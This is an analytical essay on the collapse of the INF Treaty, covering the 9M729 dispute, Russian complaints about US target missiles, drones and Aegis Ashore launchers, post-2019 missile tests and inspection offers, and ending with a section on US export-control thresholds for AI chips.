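The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) raised another doubt in *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*. Press reports placed the tests at Kapustin Yar, in western Russia. SIPRI argued that Russia could test only short-range missiles there unless it used a landing area in Kazakhstan, 2,000 kilometres away, and that nobody had published evidence of such flights. This objection is weaker for a cruise missile than for a ballistic one, because a cruise missile can turn and could cover 1,000 kilometres by flying circuits over a much smaller test site.

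### Russia's figure of 480 kilometres

Ryabkov said in November 2018 that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian military showed a launcher and a missile canister to reporters and foreign attachés. *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that officials gave the 9M729's maximum range as 480 kilometres, 10 less than the older 9M728's. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who had earlier suggested that Russia tested a naval missile from a mobile launcher, examined the briefing in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019). A cutaway diagram showed almost the same engine, fuel tank and fuel system in both missiles. The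 Russians said the 9M729 was 0.53 metres longer because it had a larger warhead and different guidance.

The treaty measured a missile's range by how far it could fly before running out of fuel, so a short test flight could not show that the missile complied. Russia's claim about the maximum range, if true, would have shown that it did, but the claim depended on what was inside the missile. If the extra length held fuel, a missile body half a metre wide would have room for about 100 litres more, which could add two or three hundred kilometres, by a rough comparison with other cruise missiles. A canister and a diagram could not show whether the extra length held fuel, and SIPRI later noted that it was unclear whether the canister even contained a 9M729.

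Lieutenant General Matveyevskiy, the commander of Russia's missile and artillery forces, went further and said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental ones, had flown less than the treaty's limit. Podvig called this "a very strong statement" and urged the United States to say plainly whether it was false.

He also noticed that the table on display left out naval missiles, which Russia must have tested somewhere, so it was unclear whether Matveyevskiy's statement covered them. The omission matters because the United States was accusing Russia of passing off 9M729 tests as tests of a missile not meant for use on land. If Russia had recorded the long flights as naval tests, its table would have left out the flights in dispute.

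Judging by the evidence public in early 2019, the American charge was probably right, though accepting it required trusting American intelligence a good deal. Russia denied for years that the missile existed, then displayed it. According to Coats, Russia also refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher, the subject on which a detailed answer would have helped it most if the charge was false.

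### Three complaints in reply

Russia responded to the US accusation of July 2014 with accusations of its own. On 30 July, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation* (2014), the Foreign Ministry called the US claim unfounded and said it had "many complaints" about the United States. TASS quotes the ministry's complaints about target missiles, armed drones and the planned land-based launchers. The ministry and other Russian officials repeated these complaints as the dispute went on.

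| Date | American step | Russian reply |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Publishes the charge | Foreign Ministry names all three kinds of US equipment |
| September 2014 | Sends Gottemoeller to Moscow | Russian delegation puts all three complaints to her |
| April 2017 | Repeats the charge and lists the information it gave Russia | Foreign Ministry repeats all three complaints |
| December 2017 | Announces countermeasures | Ryabkov says that the United States is the one in breach |
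| February 2019 | Suspends its obligations and gives notice of withdrawal | Defence Ministry asks it to destroy all three kinds of equipment |

American officials saw this as a diversion. Coats described a pattern in which Russia denied wrongdoing, asked for more information so it could learn how the United States had detected the missile, and made "false counter-accusations".

The timing supports him, because Russia had said little in public about the target missiles since 2001 and raised them again within days of the American announcement. Russia also had a strong reason to call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission if it believed the United States was flying banned missiles and building banned launchers, but the United States called the 2016 meeting.

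Russia's complaints predated 2014. It had raised the target missiles and the drones more than a decade earlier, long before anyone accused it over the 9M729, and the launchers were a newer American plan. The complaint about drones also had enough legal substance to worry the State Department's own lawyers.

The timing of the American accusation was also open to suspicion. The United States had considered the missile a compliance concern since 2011 but published the charge during a confrontation over Ukraine. USNI News' *Russian Nuclear Treaty Violation* (2014) describes the view in Moscow that Washington had kept quiet about long-running tests while it wanted good relations, and had now raised them to increase the pressure.

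Russia probably thought its legal arguments were sound, at least about the drones, and pressed them when they were useful. They were particularly useful after July 2014 because both governments were thinking about who would be blamed if the treaty failed. Stephen Rademaker, a former Bush administration official, told Congress that month that Russia wanted to leave and that the United States should make sure Russia alone paid "the political and diplomatic price". Its three complaints against the United States helped Russia argue that both sides were to blame.

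### Expert meetings from 2014 to 2018

The two governments held their first talks on the charges in Moscow in September 2014. Mikhail Ulyanov, who led the Russian side, told the newspaper Kommersant that even in private the Americans had made their case only "in general terms, without specifics". He called the conversation difficult but professional. *Cruise Missiles vs. UAVs* (Chernenko, Belyaninov and Safronov, 2014) also reports that the Americans proposed unspecified "transparency measures". Neither side was satisfied, but they agreed to keep talking.

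Technical experts met again in April 2015. In October 2016 the United States called a session of the commission, amid reports that Russia was building more of the missiles than it needed for tests. The commission had not met for at least 13 years, and Chernenko and colleagues say the United States had stopped the meetings. The delegations met in mid-November and each side presented its concerns, but they made no progress.

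The commission met for the last time from 12 to 14 December 2017, in Geneva. A few days earlier the Trump administration had announced that it would begin research on a ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody built or tested one. It also promised economic measures against companies involved in making the 9M729, and sanctioned two of them later that month. The delegations in Geneva agreed that the treaty still played "an important role" and that they would work to preserve it. After one more meeting of experts, in June 2018, Russia still denied the charge.

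The two oldest complaints should have been fairly easy to settle at these meetings. Pifer and Meier thought experts in the commission could agree on wording to separate target rockets from banned missiles, and drones from cruise missiles. The 9M729 was a much harder problem because, if it had a banned range, Russia would have had to destroy every missile of the type and all associated launchers, including any used for tests.

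Pifer and Meier report that the 9M729 used a different launcher from the older Iskander cruise missile, but SIPRI thought it might use the same one. If so, the treaty's type rule would have made every Iskander launcher of that type count as a launcher for a banned missile.

### The exchange that Russia offered in January 2019

On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. Ryabkov later said that Russia had almost finished replying to the latest American questions when Trump made the announcement, according to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend its own obligations, and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

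The delegations met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range. In return, the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

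Defense Daily reported that Andrea Thompson, who led the American delegation, compared looking at a parked missile to trying to tell how far a car could go just by seeing it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that his side had brought "constructive proposals" and the Americans an "ultimatum", according to Space War's *Russia, US in war of words over arms treaty*.

According to that report, the United States wanted to see the missile in a test. But after the Russian display a week later, Thompson said that even having American observers at a firing would not be enough. A firing might not have shown the missile's full range, because the Russians could have put less fuel in the tank or programmed a shorter flight. Rejecting a test also meant that Russia, if it was innocent, would have had no obvious way to prove it.

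A more thorough inspection might have come close. Russia would have had to take the missile out of its canister and let American engineers measure the fuel tank and study the engine. It would also have had to explain how high and fast the missile normally flew, and produce its records of the tests from the fixed launcher. Much of this information would help an opponent shoot the missile down.

The United States also had secrets to protect. To prove its case against the 9M729, it might have had to reveal which satellites, radars or informants had identified the missile, and Russia could then have hidden later tests from them. It would also have had to show Russian officers the computers and software, as well as the contents of the launch tubes, to answer the complaint about the launchers in Romania.

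SIPRI had suggested that the two sides start with a single exchange of visits. Americans would have gone to the Russian missile units at Kapustin Yar and Elanskiy, and Russians to the sites in Romania and Poland. The visits would have been more a gesture of goodwill than proof of compliance. Russia asked for more in its Geneva offer, which would have required the United States to show that it could not convert the launchers. The United States may have been unable to do so, since a Tomahawk would physically fit in the cells.

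The exchange was also uneven. The treaty's express test for cruise missiles was how far they could fly, so the Americans were entitled to ask what the 9M729 could do, but the treaty had no such test of capability for launchers. If the United States had agreed to prove that nobody could convert the Romanian site, it would have come close to accepting Russia's view that the mere ability to fire a Tomahawk made a launcher illegal. That would have been a good reason to refuse, though American officials did not give it as theirs.

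Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on arms control in Obama's White House, thought the Trump administration was wasting an opportunity. He told Military Times (*With days to go before deadline, nuclear treaty seems doomed*, 2019) that Russia "has blinked" by offering to show the missile, and that the United States should postpone its withdrawal and negotiate. Ryabkov, however, said Washington had already told Moscow through diplomatic channels that its decision was final. No officials from the United States or other NATO countries attended the display on 23 January.

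### Suspension and withdrawal

NATO's foreign ministers had endorsed the American finding on 4 December 2018, the day Pompeo set his deadline. A year earlier, the allies had said only that a Russian missile system "raises serious concerns". On 1 February 2019, the French foreign ministry said that France, "alongside its partners and allies", had concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty. The allies' support is some evidence for the charge, because they had been slow to give it and several had good reason to want the treaty to survive, since missiles of this range could reach them from Russia. It isn't proof, because the allies may have relied heavily on American intelligence.

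A last round of talks in Beijing ended on 31 January 2019 with "no progress", Ryabkov said (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Deputy Foreign Minister Says 'No Progress' on INF Talks*, 2019). On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required. Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day.

Five days later the Russian Defence Ministry summoned the American defence attaché to receive a note. Interfax's *Russian Defense Ministry invites U.S. defense attache for handing note* (2019) reported that the note proposed the United States use the treaty's remaining months to return to compliance by destroying its land-based Mk-41 launchers, target missiles and armed drones. The proposal copied the American demand that Russia destroy the 9M729. Russia can't have expected the United States to scrap the Predator's successors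 and a NATO missile defence site for a treaty both governments had just suspended, so the note was probably meant to influence the public argument over who was to blame. The US mission to NATO answered the next day that the United States was in "full compliance", according to Radio Farda's *Russia Demands U.S. Destroy Missile-Defense System In Romania, Military Drones*.

NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said in June 2019 that Russia could still save the treaty. The commission did not meet that year, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

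### Why the treaty ended

The 9M729 gave the United States its legal grounds for suspending the treaty and most of its case for leaving. The missile also reduced support for the treaty in Congress, which authorised up to $58 million in late 2017 for a response that included work on an American missile of the same class.

There are several theories about why Russia would have built it. Coats thought Russia wanted precise missiles to threaten Europe while the treaty still restrained the United States. Russian officials had complained for years that their neighbours could have such missiles and Russia could not. Pifer and Meier report that in 2005 Russian officials suggested the two countries end the treaty together, but Washington refused.

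SIPRI preferred a third explanation, that Russia wanted to be able to destroy American missile defences in Europe. The dates don't fit this very well as the original motive. Coats put the start of development in the mid-2000s, and the first tests reportedly took place in 2008, but the United States announced its plan for land-based Aegis sites only in September 2009. Russia therefore can't have begun the 9M729 in response to the launchers in Romania, though it might have been reacting to earlier American plans. The launchers may have strengthened its decision to deploy the missile, which it reportedly did in December 2016, seven months after the Romanian site opened.

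American motives also went beyond the 9M729. When Trump announced the withdrawal, he also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and was expanding its force of intermediate-range missiles. A Carnegie Endowment summary published that winter reported that US officials called competition with China the major reason. Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, had said in 2017 that the Russian violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", and in December 2017 the administration was still promising to preserve the treaty. Russia had already deployed the missile by then, so the violation alone does not explain why Trump changed course ten months later.

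China had been building missiles of the kind the treaty banned for years while American governments kept to the treaty. Without Russia's 9M729 missile, a president who wanted to leave would have faced much more opposition from Congress and the allies. Russia might have saved the treaty by destroying the missile early, perhaps in 2014. It is less certain that destroying it at the end of 2018 would have been enough.

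The three Russian complaints did much less than the 9M729 dispute to end the treaty. The United States did not leave because of them, and settling all three would not have removed its objection to the missile. They did make Russia less likely to concede, because it could refuse to give up a missile while the United States kept equipment that Moscow called illegal. The launchers mattered most of the three. According to press reports, Russia asked for something in return at Geneva only on the launchers, and not on the target missiles or drones, which it had been complaining about since around the turn of the century.

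## What happened to the disputed weapons after the treaty, 2019 to 2026

When the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, the United States and Russia became free to build and test ground-launched missiles of any range. Their actions since then can help show how quickly a government could have turned exempt equipment into a weapon, and whether it wanted to, but they cannot make an earlier launch or launcher illegal.

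### The Tomahawk test of August 2019

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the US Defense Department fired a Tomahawk from San Nicolas Island, off California. The department's statement, in DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019), says the missile left a "ground mobile launcher" and hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres. Willett reports in *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF* that the Navy ran the test with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office and used a Mk-41 launcher.

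Some people wondered whether the United States could have prepared such a test so quickly without secretly breaking the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists thought it could, because the missile and the launcher already existed. From the video, the Pentagon seemed to have simply bolted a Mk-41 launcher to a semi-trailer. Officials had also announced in March that they planned to fly a ground-launched Tomahawk in August.

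A Pentagon spokesperson told Willett that the "system tested" was not the same as Aegis Ashore, which was "not capable of firing a Tomahawk missile". Reif and Bugos (2019), in *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*, also call the launcher a different configuration from the one in Romania. The test launcher stood on a trailer, while the Romanian cells are fixed in place. The spokesperson's published remarks do not explain whether the cells or the launch control computers also differed, or what equipment the crew used to plan the Tomahawk's route and load that route into the missile. The United States had defended the Romanian site largely on the grounds that it lacked such equipment.

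On 23 August, Vladimir Putin told his Security Council that the use of a Mk-41 in the test "fully justifies the claims made by Russia", according to Interfax's *U.S. missile test gives irrefutable evidence Americans violated INF Treaty*. He said the Americans had claimed that ground-based Mk-41s could not fire Tomahawks, and that the violation was now obvious. In its main public defence of the Aegis Ashore sites, the State Department had made that claim only about the Aegis Ashore system, so the test disproved a broader claim than the department had made there.

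Putin made a better point when he asked, in a remark quoted by DW, how Russia would know what the United States was deploying in Romania and Poland. PBS reported that he had also argued that firing a Tomahawk from those sites would need only "software tweaks". The test removed any doubt that the launcher worked on land, but it did not show that changing the software was enough. Russia still had only the American government's word about the rest of the equipment.

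If the treaty had still bound the United States, the same test would have been an illegal flight test of a ground-launched cruise missile. The exception for testing naval missiles on land would not have applied, because it required a fixed launcher. Under the launcher type rules, every land-based launcher of the same type would then have counted as a launcher for a banned missile.

If the United States had held the California test while the treaty was in force, the legality of the Romanian site would have depended on whether its launcher and the trailer launcher were the same type. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they were. On that view, a single test would have made the Romanian site illegal, even if nobody had ever brought a Tomahawk there. The United States would have had to argue that different software and support equipment made the Romanian launcher a different type. It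 therefore had a strong reason not to hold such a test before the treaty ended, and no published evidence shows that it held one.

The test also gives a rough idea of how long a conversion would have taken. The United States suspended its obligations in February and flew the missile in August, so it needed about six months at most to put a Mk-41 on a trailer and equip it for one Tomahawk, unless it did some of the work earlier. Converting the Romanian site might have been quicker because it already had launch cells, power and crews. But firing one missile at a chosen target on a home range is much easier than setting up a unit that can receive new targets and fire repeatedly. Theodore Postol's comparison with installing a driver on a laptop looks too optimistic, though the conversion would hardly have taken years.

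### The ballistic missile test of December 2019

On 12 December 2019 the US Air Force launched a prototype ballistic missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It flew more than 500 kilometres and fell into the ocean. Two weeks later Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that technology "earlier used to launch target missiles" had made the test possible. He called this "direct proof" of what Russia had been saying for years, according to Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Tests Second Medium-Range Missile*.

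The Pentagon did not name the booster. Some experts thought, from the missile's appearance, that it was the Castor 4B, a solid-fuel rocket stage about nine metres long. According to Parsch (2007), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the US Navy had used this stage as a target in three tests of Aegis and the SM-3 between November 2005 and December 2006. But The War Zone's *Pentagon Conducts First Test Of Non-Nuclear Capable Ballistic Missile Post-INF Treaty (Updated)* (2019) notes that the Castor 4 was out of production, although its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, still listed it and might have been able to restart the line. The article suggests another of the company's motors, the Orion 50S XLG, as an alternative.

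The link to the people who launch targets is much firmer. The mission director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Rose, was chief of the Air Force's Small Launch and Targets Division, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Risk reduction test of ground-launched ballistic missile successful*. Her division runs a programme that has disposed of or refurbished the motors of retired intercontinental missiles since 1972. It awarded Northrop Grumman the contract in 12 days, and the missile flew within nine months of the award, compared with the usual 24 months for such a mission.

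Ryabkov was probably right about the technology, broadly speaking, whichever motor the Air Force used. An organisation experienced in launching targets and other rockets made a prototype of a formerly banned missile in less than a year. This supports the old Russian concern that the exemption for booster systems let the United States keep much of the knowledge it would need for an intermediate-range weapon.

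But the prototype was far from a usable weapon. It flew from a fixed stand, whereas the Pentagon had said in March that it wanted a mobile missile with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres. Reif and Bugos write that neither 2019 test involved a system the Pentagon planned to field. An army would also need a mobile launcher, trained crews, a production line and a working warhead. Congress gave the Pentagon $40 million less than the $96 million it had requested for such missiles in the 2020 budget, and barred it from spending that year's money on buying or deploying them.

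The test also does not show that the earlier target launches were illegal. The exemption depended on the purpose of each launch at the time, and a government can use knowledge from a lawful programme for something else once the law has changed. If the treaty had still been in force, the test might have ended the exemption for the rocket involved. The War Zone said the video strongly suggested a manoeuvrable re-entry vehicle, which steers a warhead as it descends. Flying one would have counted as a test for weapon delivery, and the type rule would then have covered any rockets of the same type the United States was keeping as targets.

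If the motor was a Castor 4B, it is also unclear whether the targets qualified for the exemption. By the American account, a party could use only types of booster stage that existed on 1 June 1988, and Parsch dates the first launch of a Castor 4B on its own to July 1996. The United States could have answered that the 4B was not a new type but a later version of the Castor 4, which had flown since the 1970s. That may well be right, but the United States had not needed this argument for Hera, which was built from Minuteman II stages. The Russian Foreign Ministry did not raise the 4B's eligibility when it revived its complaint in 2014.

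The United States could also launch the Castor target from the cargo hold of a C-17 transport aircraft. In 2000, Gennady Khromov, the former Soviet negotiator, had recommended "aviation boosters" as a legal alternative to Hera. By 2007, then, the United States had a target it could launch in much the way he apparently had in mind, and launching it that way would have avoided the dispute.

### One-way attack drones

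While the treaty was in force, the argument over drones was mainly about the Predator and other aircraft that return to base. Since 2022 Russia has used large numbers of one-way attack drones. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself as the Geran-2. It is about three and a half metres long, with a triangular wing and a propeller driven by a small piston engine. It carries a warhead of some tens of kilograms and explodes on impact. Published estimates of its range vary widely, but most are well over 1,000 kilometres.

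A weapon like the Shahed fits the treaty's definition of a cruise missile with little room for argument. It has no crew, has its own engine and stays up by the lift of its wings, and its owner has deployed it to deliver a weapon. Crews launch it from the ground, often from a rack on the back of a truck, with a small rocket that drops away after take-off. The definition sets no minimum for speed, size or explosive power, so the Shahed fits even though it is slower and cheaper than a Tomahawk.

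The argument the United States used to defend the Predator would not exempt the Shahed. The United States said that "missile" meant a one-way system, and a Shahed flies one way. The Shahed also has a point of impact and a launcher, and the Predator's lack of both was the strongest support for the American view. Russia interpreted the term more broadly, and even the protocol that Ryabkov says Russia offered would have excluded only recoverable drones. If the treaty had survived, Russia's production of the Geran-2 would have contradicted both governments' interpretations.

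A treaty that applied the American distinction between one-way and reusable aircraft would have allowed the Predator and banned the Shahed, although news reports call both drones. Russia did not breach the INF Treaty by using Shaheds, because the treaty had ended three years before the war in which Russia used them.

### New American rules for exporting large drones

A similar argument about drones and missiles continued under another 1987 agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime. Under it, 35 countries voluntarily try to limit the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these. Category I includes the Reaper drone (MQ-9) but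 no crewed aircraft, however much they can carry.

In March 2018 the United States proposed that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime move some slower drones into a less restricted category. The proposal defined "cruise missile" and kept cruise missiles under the strict rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The INF Treaty was still in force then, and Russia was still complaining about American drones. If Ryabkov's account is accurate, the United States refused to write a distinction between drones and cruise missiles into the INF Treaty even though it was asking for one in the export regime. The comparison is imperfect because the export regime is voluntary and its members can change its guidelines without a US Senate vote.

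In July 2020 the Trump administration unilaterally announced that it would treat selected Category I drones that could not fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour as though they belonged in the less restricted category. The Biden administration kept this policy. On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, describes this as a unilateral reinterpretation of the regime's guidelines. According to Al-Monitor (2025), the change made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The law firm Steptoe reports that the Commerce Department eased its own controls on some drones and drone components from 13 August 2026.

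*MTCR Reform* (2025), the transcript of a discussion at CSIS, a Washington research institute, is subtitled "What's a Missile?", a question that also arose under the INF Treaty. In both agreements, the United States wanted to classify large armed drones by their resemblance to crewed aircraft, although the text, read literally, grouped them with missiles. The new policy is consistent with what American officials had told Russia, but it is poor evidence of what the INF Treaty meant, because it came decades after the negotiations and concerns a regime with a different purpose. The United States also had a commercial reason for it. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the policy would make the country the "premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

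Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help other governments justify doing the same for conventionally armed cruise and ballistic missiles. Other experts have feared that a buyer could convert a large drone into a cruise missile, but the Congressional Research Service notes that RAND, a research institute, played down this risk in studies from 2014 and 2018.

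### Two offers to exchange inspections

After the treaty ended, Russia declared a moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, saying it would not deploy them in any region until American ones appeared there. In September 2019 Putin wrote to NATO members to ask for the same restraint. NATO believed Russia had already deployed missiles of this kind, the 9M729. A NATO spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, replied that the proposal was not "a real offer" unless Russia verifiably destroyed them.

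On 26 October 2020, Putin added a plan for verification in *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation* (Putin, 2020). Each side would check that certain missiles were absent from particular sites, with Russia checking the Aegis Ashore sites in Europe and the other side checking Russian bases in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia still insisted that the 9M729 had been legal, but offered to keep it out of European Russia if NATO countries took matching steps.

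Russia's 2020 proposal was easier to meet than its request in Geneva in January 2019, when it wanted the United States to show that nobody could convert the Aegis Ashore launchers. The official English text of the proposal refers to confirming the "absence" of missiles, which the United States could have done by opening its launch cells. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) instead describes the proposal as another demand for proof that the launchers could not fire offensive missiles.

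| Date and author of the offer | What the US side would show at Aegis Ashore | What Russia would show |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019, Russia | That nobody could convert the launchers to fire cruise missiles | The 9M729, and that it could not fly to a banned range |
| October 2020, Russia | That the sites held no missiles of the formerly banned range | That there were no 9M729s at its bases in Kaliningrad |
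| January 2022, United States | That the sites held no Tomahawks | Similar openness at two missile bases of American choice |

For the United States and its allies, the main defect in the 2020 offer was in what Russia promised. By 2019 American officials had told allies that Russia had four battalions of the 9M729, and an inspection in Kaliningrad would have revealed nothing about battalions elsewhere. Putin also offered to "continue" to keep the missile out of European Russia, although outside analysts had placed one of the units at Kapustin Yar, which is in European Russia. Accepting the offer could have looked like agreeing that those missiles did not exist. NATO continued to demand that Russia destroy the missiles.

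In December 2021, with its troops massed near Ukraine, Russia proposed a new agreement with the United States. Neither country would deploy ground-launched missiles of this class outside its own territory, or anywhere at home from which they could hit the other. This would have kept American missiles of this class out of Europe and Asia while letting Russia keep the 9M729 in western Russia, within range of much of Europe but not the United States.

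In its reply of 26 January 2022, the United States offered to discuss a way to confirm that the Aegis Ashore sites held no Tomahawks if Russia allowed similar checks at two ground-launched missile bases chosen by the United States. The Spanish newspaper El País published the confidential paper a week later, DW reported. A Pentagon spokesman appeared to confirm that it was genuine, according to The Washington Times (2022). In the paper, Washington also said that it had to consult its allies first, including Romania and Poland, TASS reported. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2022) expected the checks to be inspections and noted that they would need the consent of both countries.

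By this point both governments were willing to discuss checks on what was at the Aegis Ashore sites, without first agreeing on what the launchers could do or whether they had ever been illegal. Letting the United States choose the bases would have corrected the main fault in the 2020 offer, because it could have picked places where it believed Russia kept the 9M729.

Russia answered on 17 February. In its *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry recognised the American proposal as a version of Russia's own idea and said the two sides could consider it in the future, along with checks at "some facilities" in European Russia. But Russia would discuss arms control only as part of a package, whose most important element was an end to NATO's expansion, which the United States had already refused. The reply also denied that Russia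 was planning to invade Ukraine. The full-scale invasion began a week later, and the United States then withdrew from its strategic stability talks with Russia, where the two sides might have worked out the inspections.

Both plans failed for political reasons, not because inspections were technically impossible. In 2020 the Western governments would not accept a limited check on a missile they wanted Russia to destroy, and in 2022 Russia made a fairly modest exchange depend on a European security settlement it could not get. It is unclear whether Russia would have gone through with the inspections even without the war. If it was hiding 9M729s at one of the bases the Americans chose, it would have had to move them or refuse access.

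### Typhon and other new launchers

The United States later developed land-based launchers for the Tomahawk. The US Army's mobile Typhon system combines a variant of the Mk-41 with supporting ground equipment. The Army took Typhon to exercises in the Philippines in 2024 and in Australia in July 2025. In 2024 the United States announced that it would station the system in Germany. In July 2025 the German defence minister said that Washington was reviewing that plan and that Germany wanted to buy some Typhon systems of its own.

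A second launcher, the Mk-70, puts Mk-41 cells inside a container. The US Navy took one to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise in September 2023. Liang reports that the Navy had not fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-70 by September 2025, though the container's similarity to the Mk-41 suggests that it could. In June 2025 the Army asked companies for prototypes of a third mobile launcher for the Tomahawk.

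These weapons support part of what Russia had said about Aegis Ashore. The naval Mk-41 launcher was easy to adapt for use on land, and the United States later wanted land-based Tomahawks. Typhon would plainly have been illegal under the treaty, and it would have given Russia another reason to call the Romanian launchers illegal, because both are variants of the Mk-41.

The later record supports the US account of what the Romanian site was for. After the treaty ended, only the agreement with Romania and the risk of a Russian reaction stood in the way of putting Tomahawks at Deveselu. The United States instead built separate mobile launchers and deployed them elsewhere. According to Liang's summary, Russia complained in its August 2025 statement about Typhon, the Mk-70 and two other weapons systems. The summary includes no claim that the United States had loaded Tomahawks in Romania. This evidence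 is limited because an army would prefer mobile launchers anyway, and nobody from Russia has inspected the launch cells at Deveselu.

The Russian statement also used a type rule against HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that the United States has supplied to several countries. The United States designed a new ballistic missile for HIMARS, the Precision Strike Missile, with a maximum range of 499 kilometres, one kilometre below the treaty's threshold. In October 2021 it flew the missile farther than that. Russia pointed out that the treaty would have banned every HIMARS launcher as a result.

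Russia was right about this, assuming that the launchers all count as one type. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range by its longest flight, so this single test would have been enough to ban the missile and all launchers of the type, even those that had only ever been used for short-range rockets. The test did not violate the treaty, which had ended two years earlier.

### The end of the moratorium and of New START

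In June 2024 Putin called for Russia to resume production of the class of missiles the treaty had banned. He said Russia had made none since 2019, and cited the American launchers in Denmark and the Philippines, according to ABC News' *Putin calls for resuming production of intermediate missiles*. Five months later Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. A new ballistic missile usually takes years to develop, so Russia had probably been working on the Oreshnik well before Putin's remarks.

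On 4 August 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that the country no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. It called American deployments near Russia a "direct, strategic threat" (translation from DeCamp, 2025, *Russia Says It's No Longer Bound by Moratorium on Deployment*). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, blamed NATO and warned of "further steps".

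Russia's announcement that it was ending the moratorium probably changed less than it appeared to. If the United States was right about the 9M729, Russia had missiles of this class in the field throughout the moratorium. It had also used the Oreshnik in combat nine months before the moratorium ended. Three days before the announcement, Putin said that the Oreshnik was in serial production. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said that his country would be ready to receive it by the end of 2025, with deployment in 2026. Russia still had an argument for ending the moratorium, which applied to a region only while American missiles stayed out of it. The United States had brought launchers to Europe and Asia, though mostly for exercises.

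After the INF Treaty ended, New START was the only treaty that limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It was signed in 2010 and covered long-range nuclear weapons but not intermediate-range missiles. In February 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, and its terms allowed no further extension. In January 2022 the United States offered to negotiate on what should follow New START and on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and Russia called those missiles a priority for its dialogue with Washington. The invasion of Ukraine cut off that exchange before the two sides had agreed on which missiles to limit. New START expired in February 2026.

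## How rules on AI chips separate controlled from exempt hardware, 2022 to 2026

No treaty limiting AI chips is known to exist, so the best working example of a line between controlled and exempt chips comes from American export rules. Since October 2022 the US government has required companies to get a licence before selling certain chips to China. It has had to define those chips without restricting the ones in phones, cars and games consoles. It has moved the line more than once after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, released a chip that fell just below it.

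### What the chips do

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, chips repeatedly run the model on large amounts of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights. In inference, chips run the finished model for its users without changing the weights.

The same chip can usually handle both training and inference, but the two have different hardware needs. Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, and because thousands of chips may work on one model at once, they also need fast connections to keep their results in sync. During inference, such as when a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for each word or part of a word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. A designer can therefore make a chip that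 is good at inference but poor at training, and a rule that measures only arithmetic will understate its usefulness for inference.

### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, created a category of controlled chips, numbered 3A090, on 7 October 2022. A chip belonged to it only if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, or be programmable to do so. Traffic with memory chips did not count towards the 600 gigabytes.

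The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips generally perform more operations a second on shorter numbers, so multiplying operations a second by bit length gives much the same score whichever length the maker quotes. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. These figures were just high enough to bring it under the controls.

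The condition on data exchange kept gaming cards out of the category. A powerful gaming card may do as much arithmetic as an older AI chip, but it normally works alone in a personal computer and has no fast link to other cards.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained its aims more fully a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It was concerned that China would train advanced AI models on such chips and use the models to improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The bureau based its rules on chip speed because speed is easier to establish than what a buyer will do with the chip.

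### The H800 and the limit on connections

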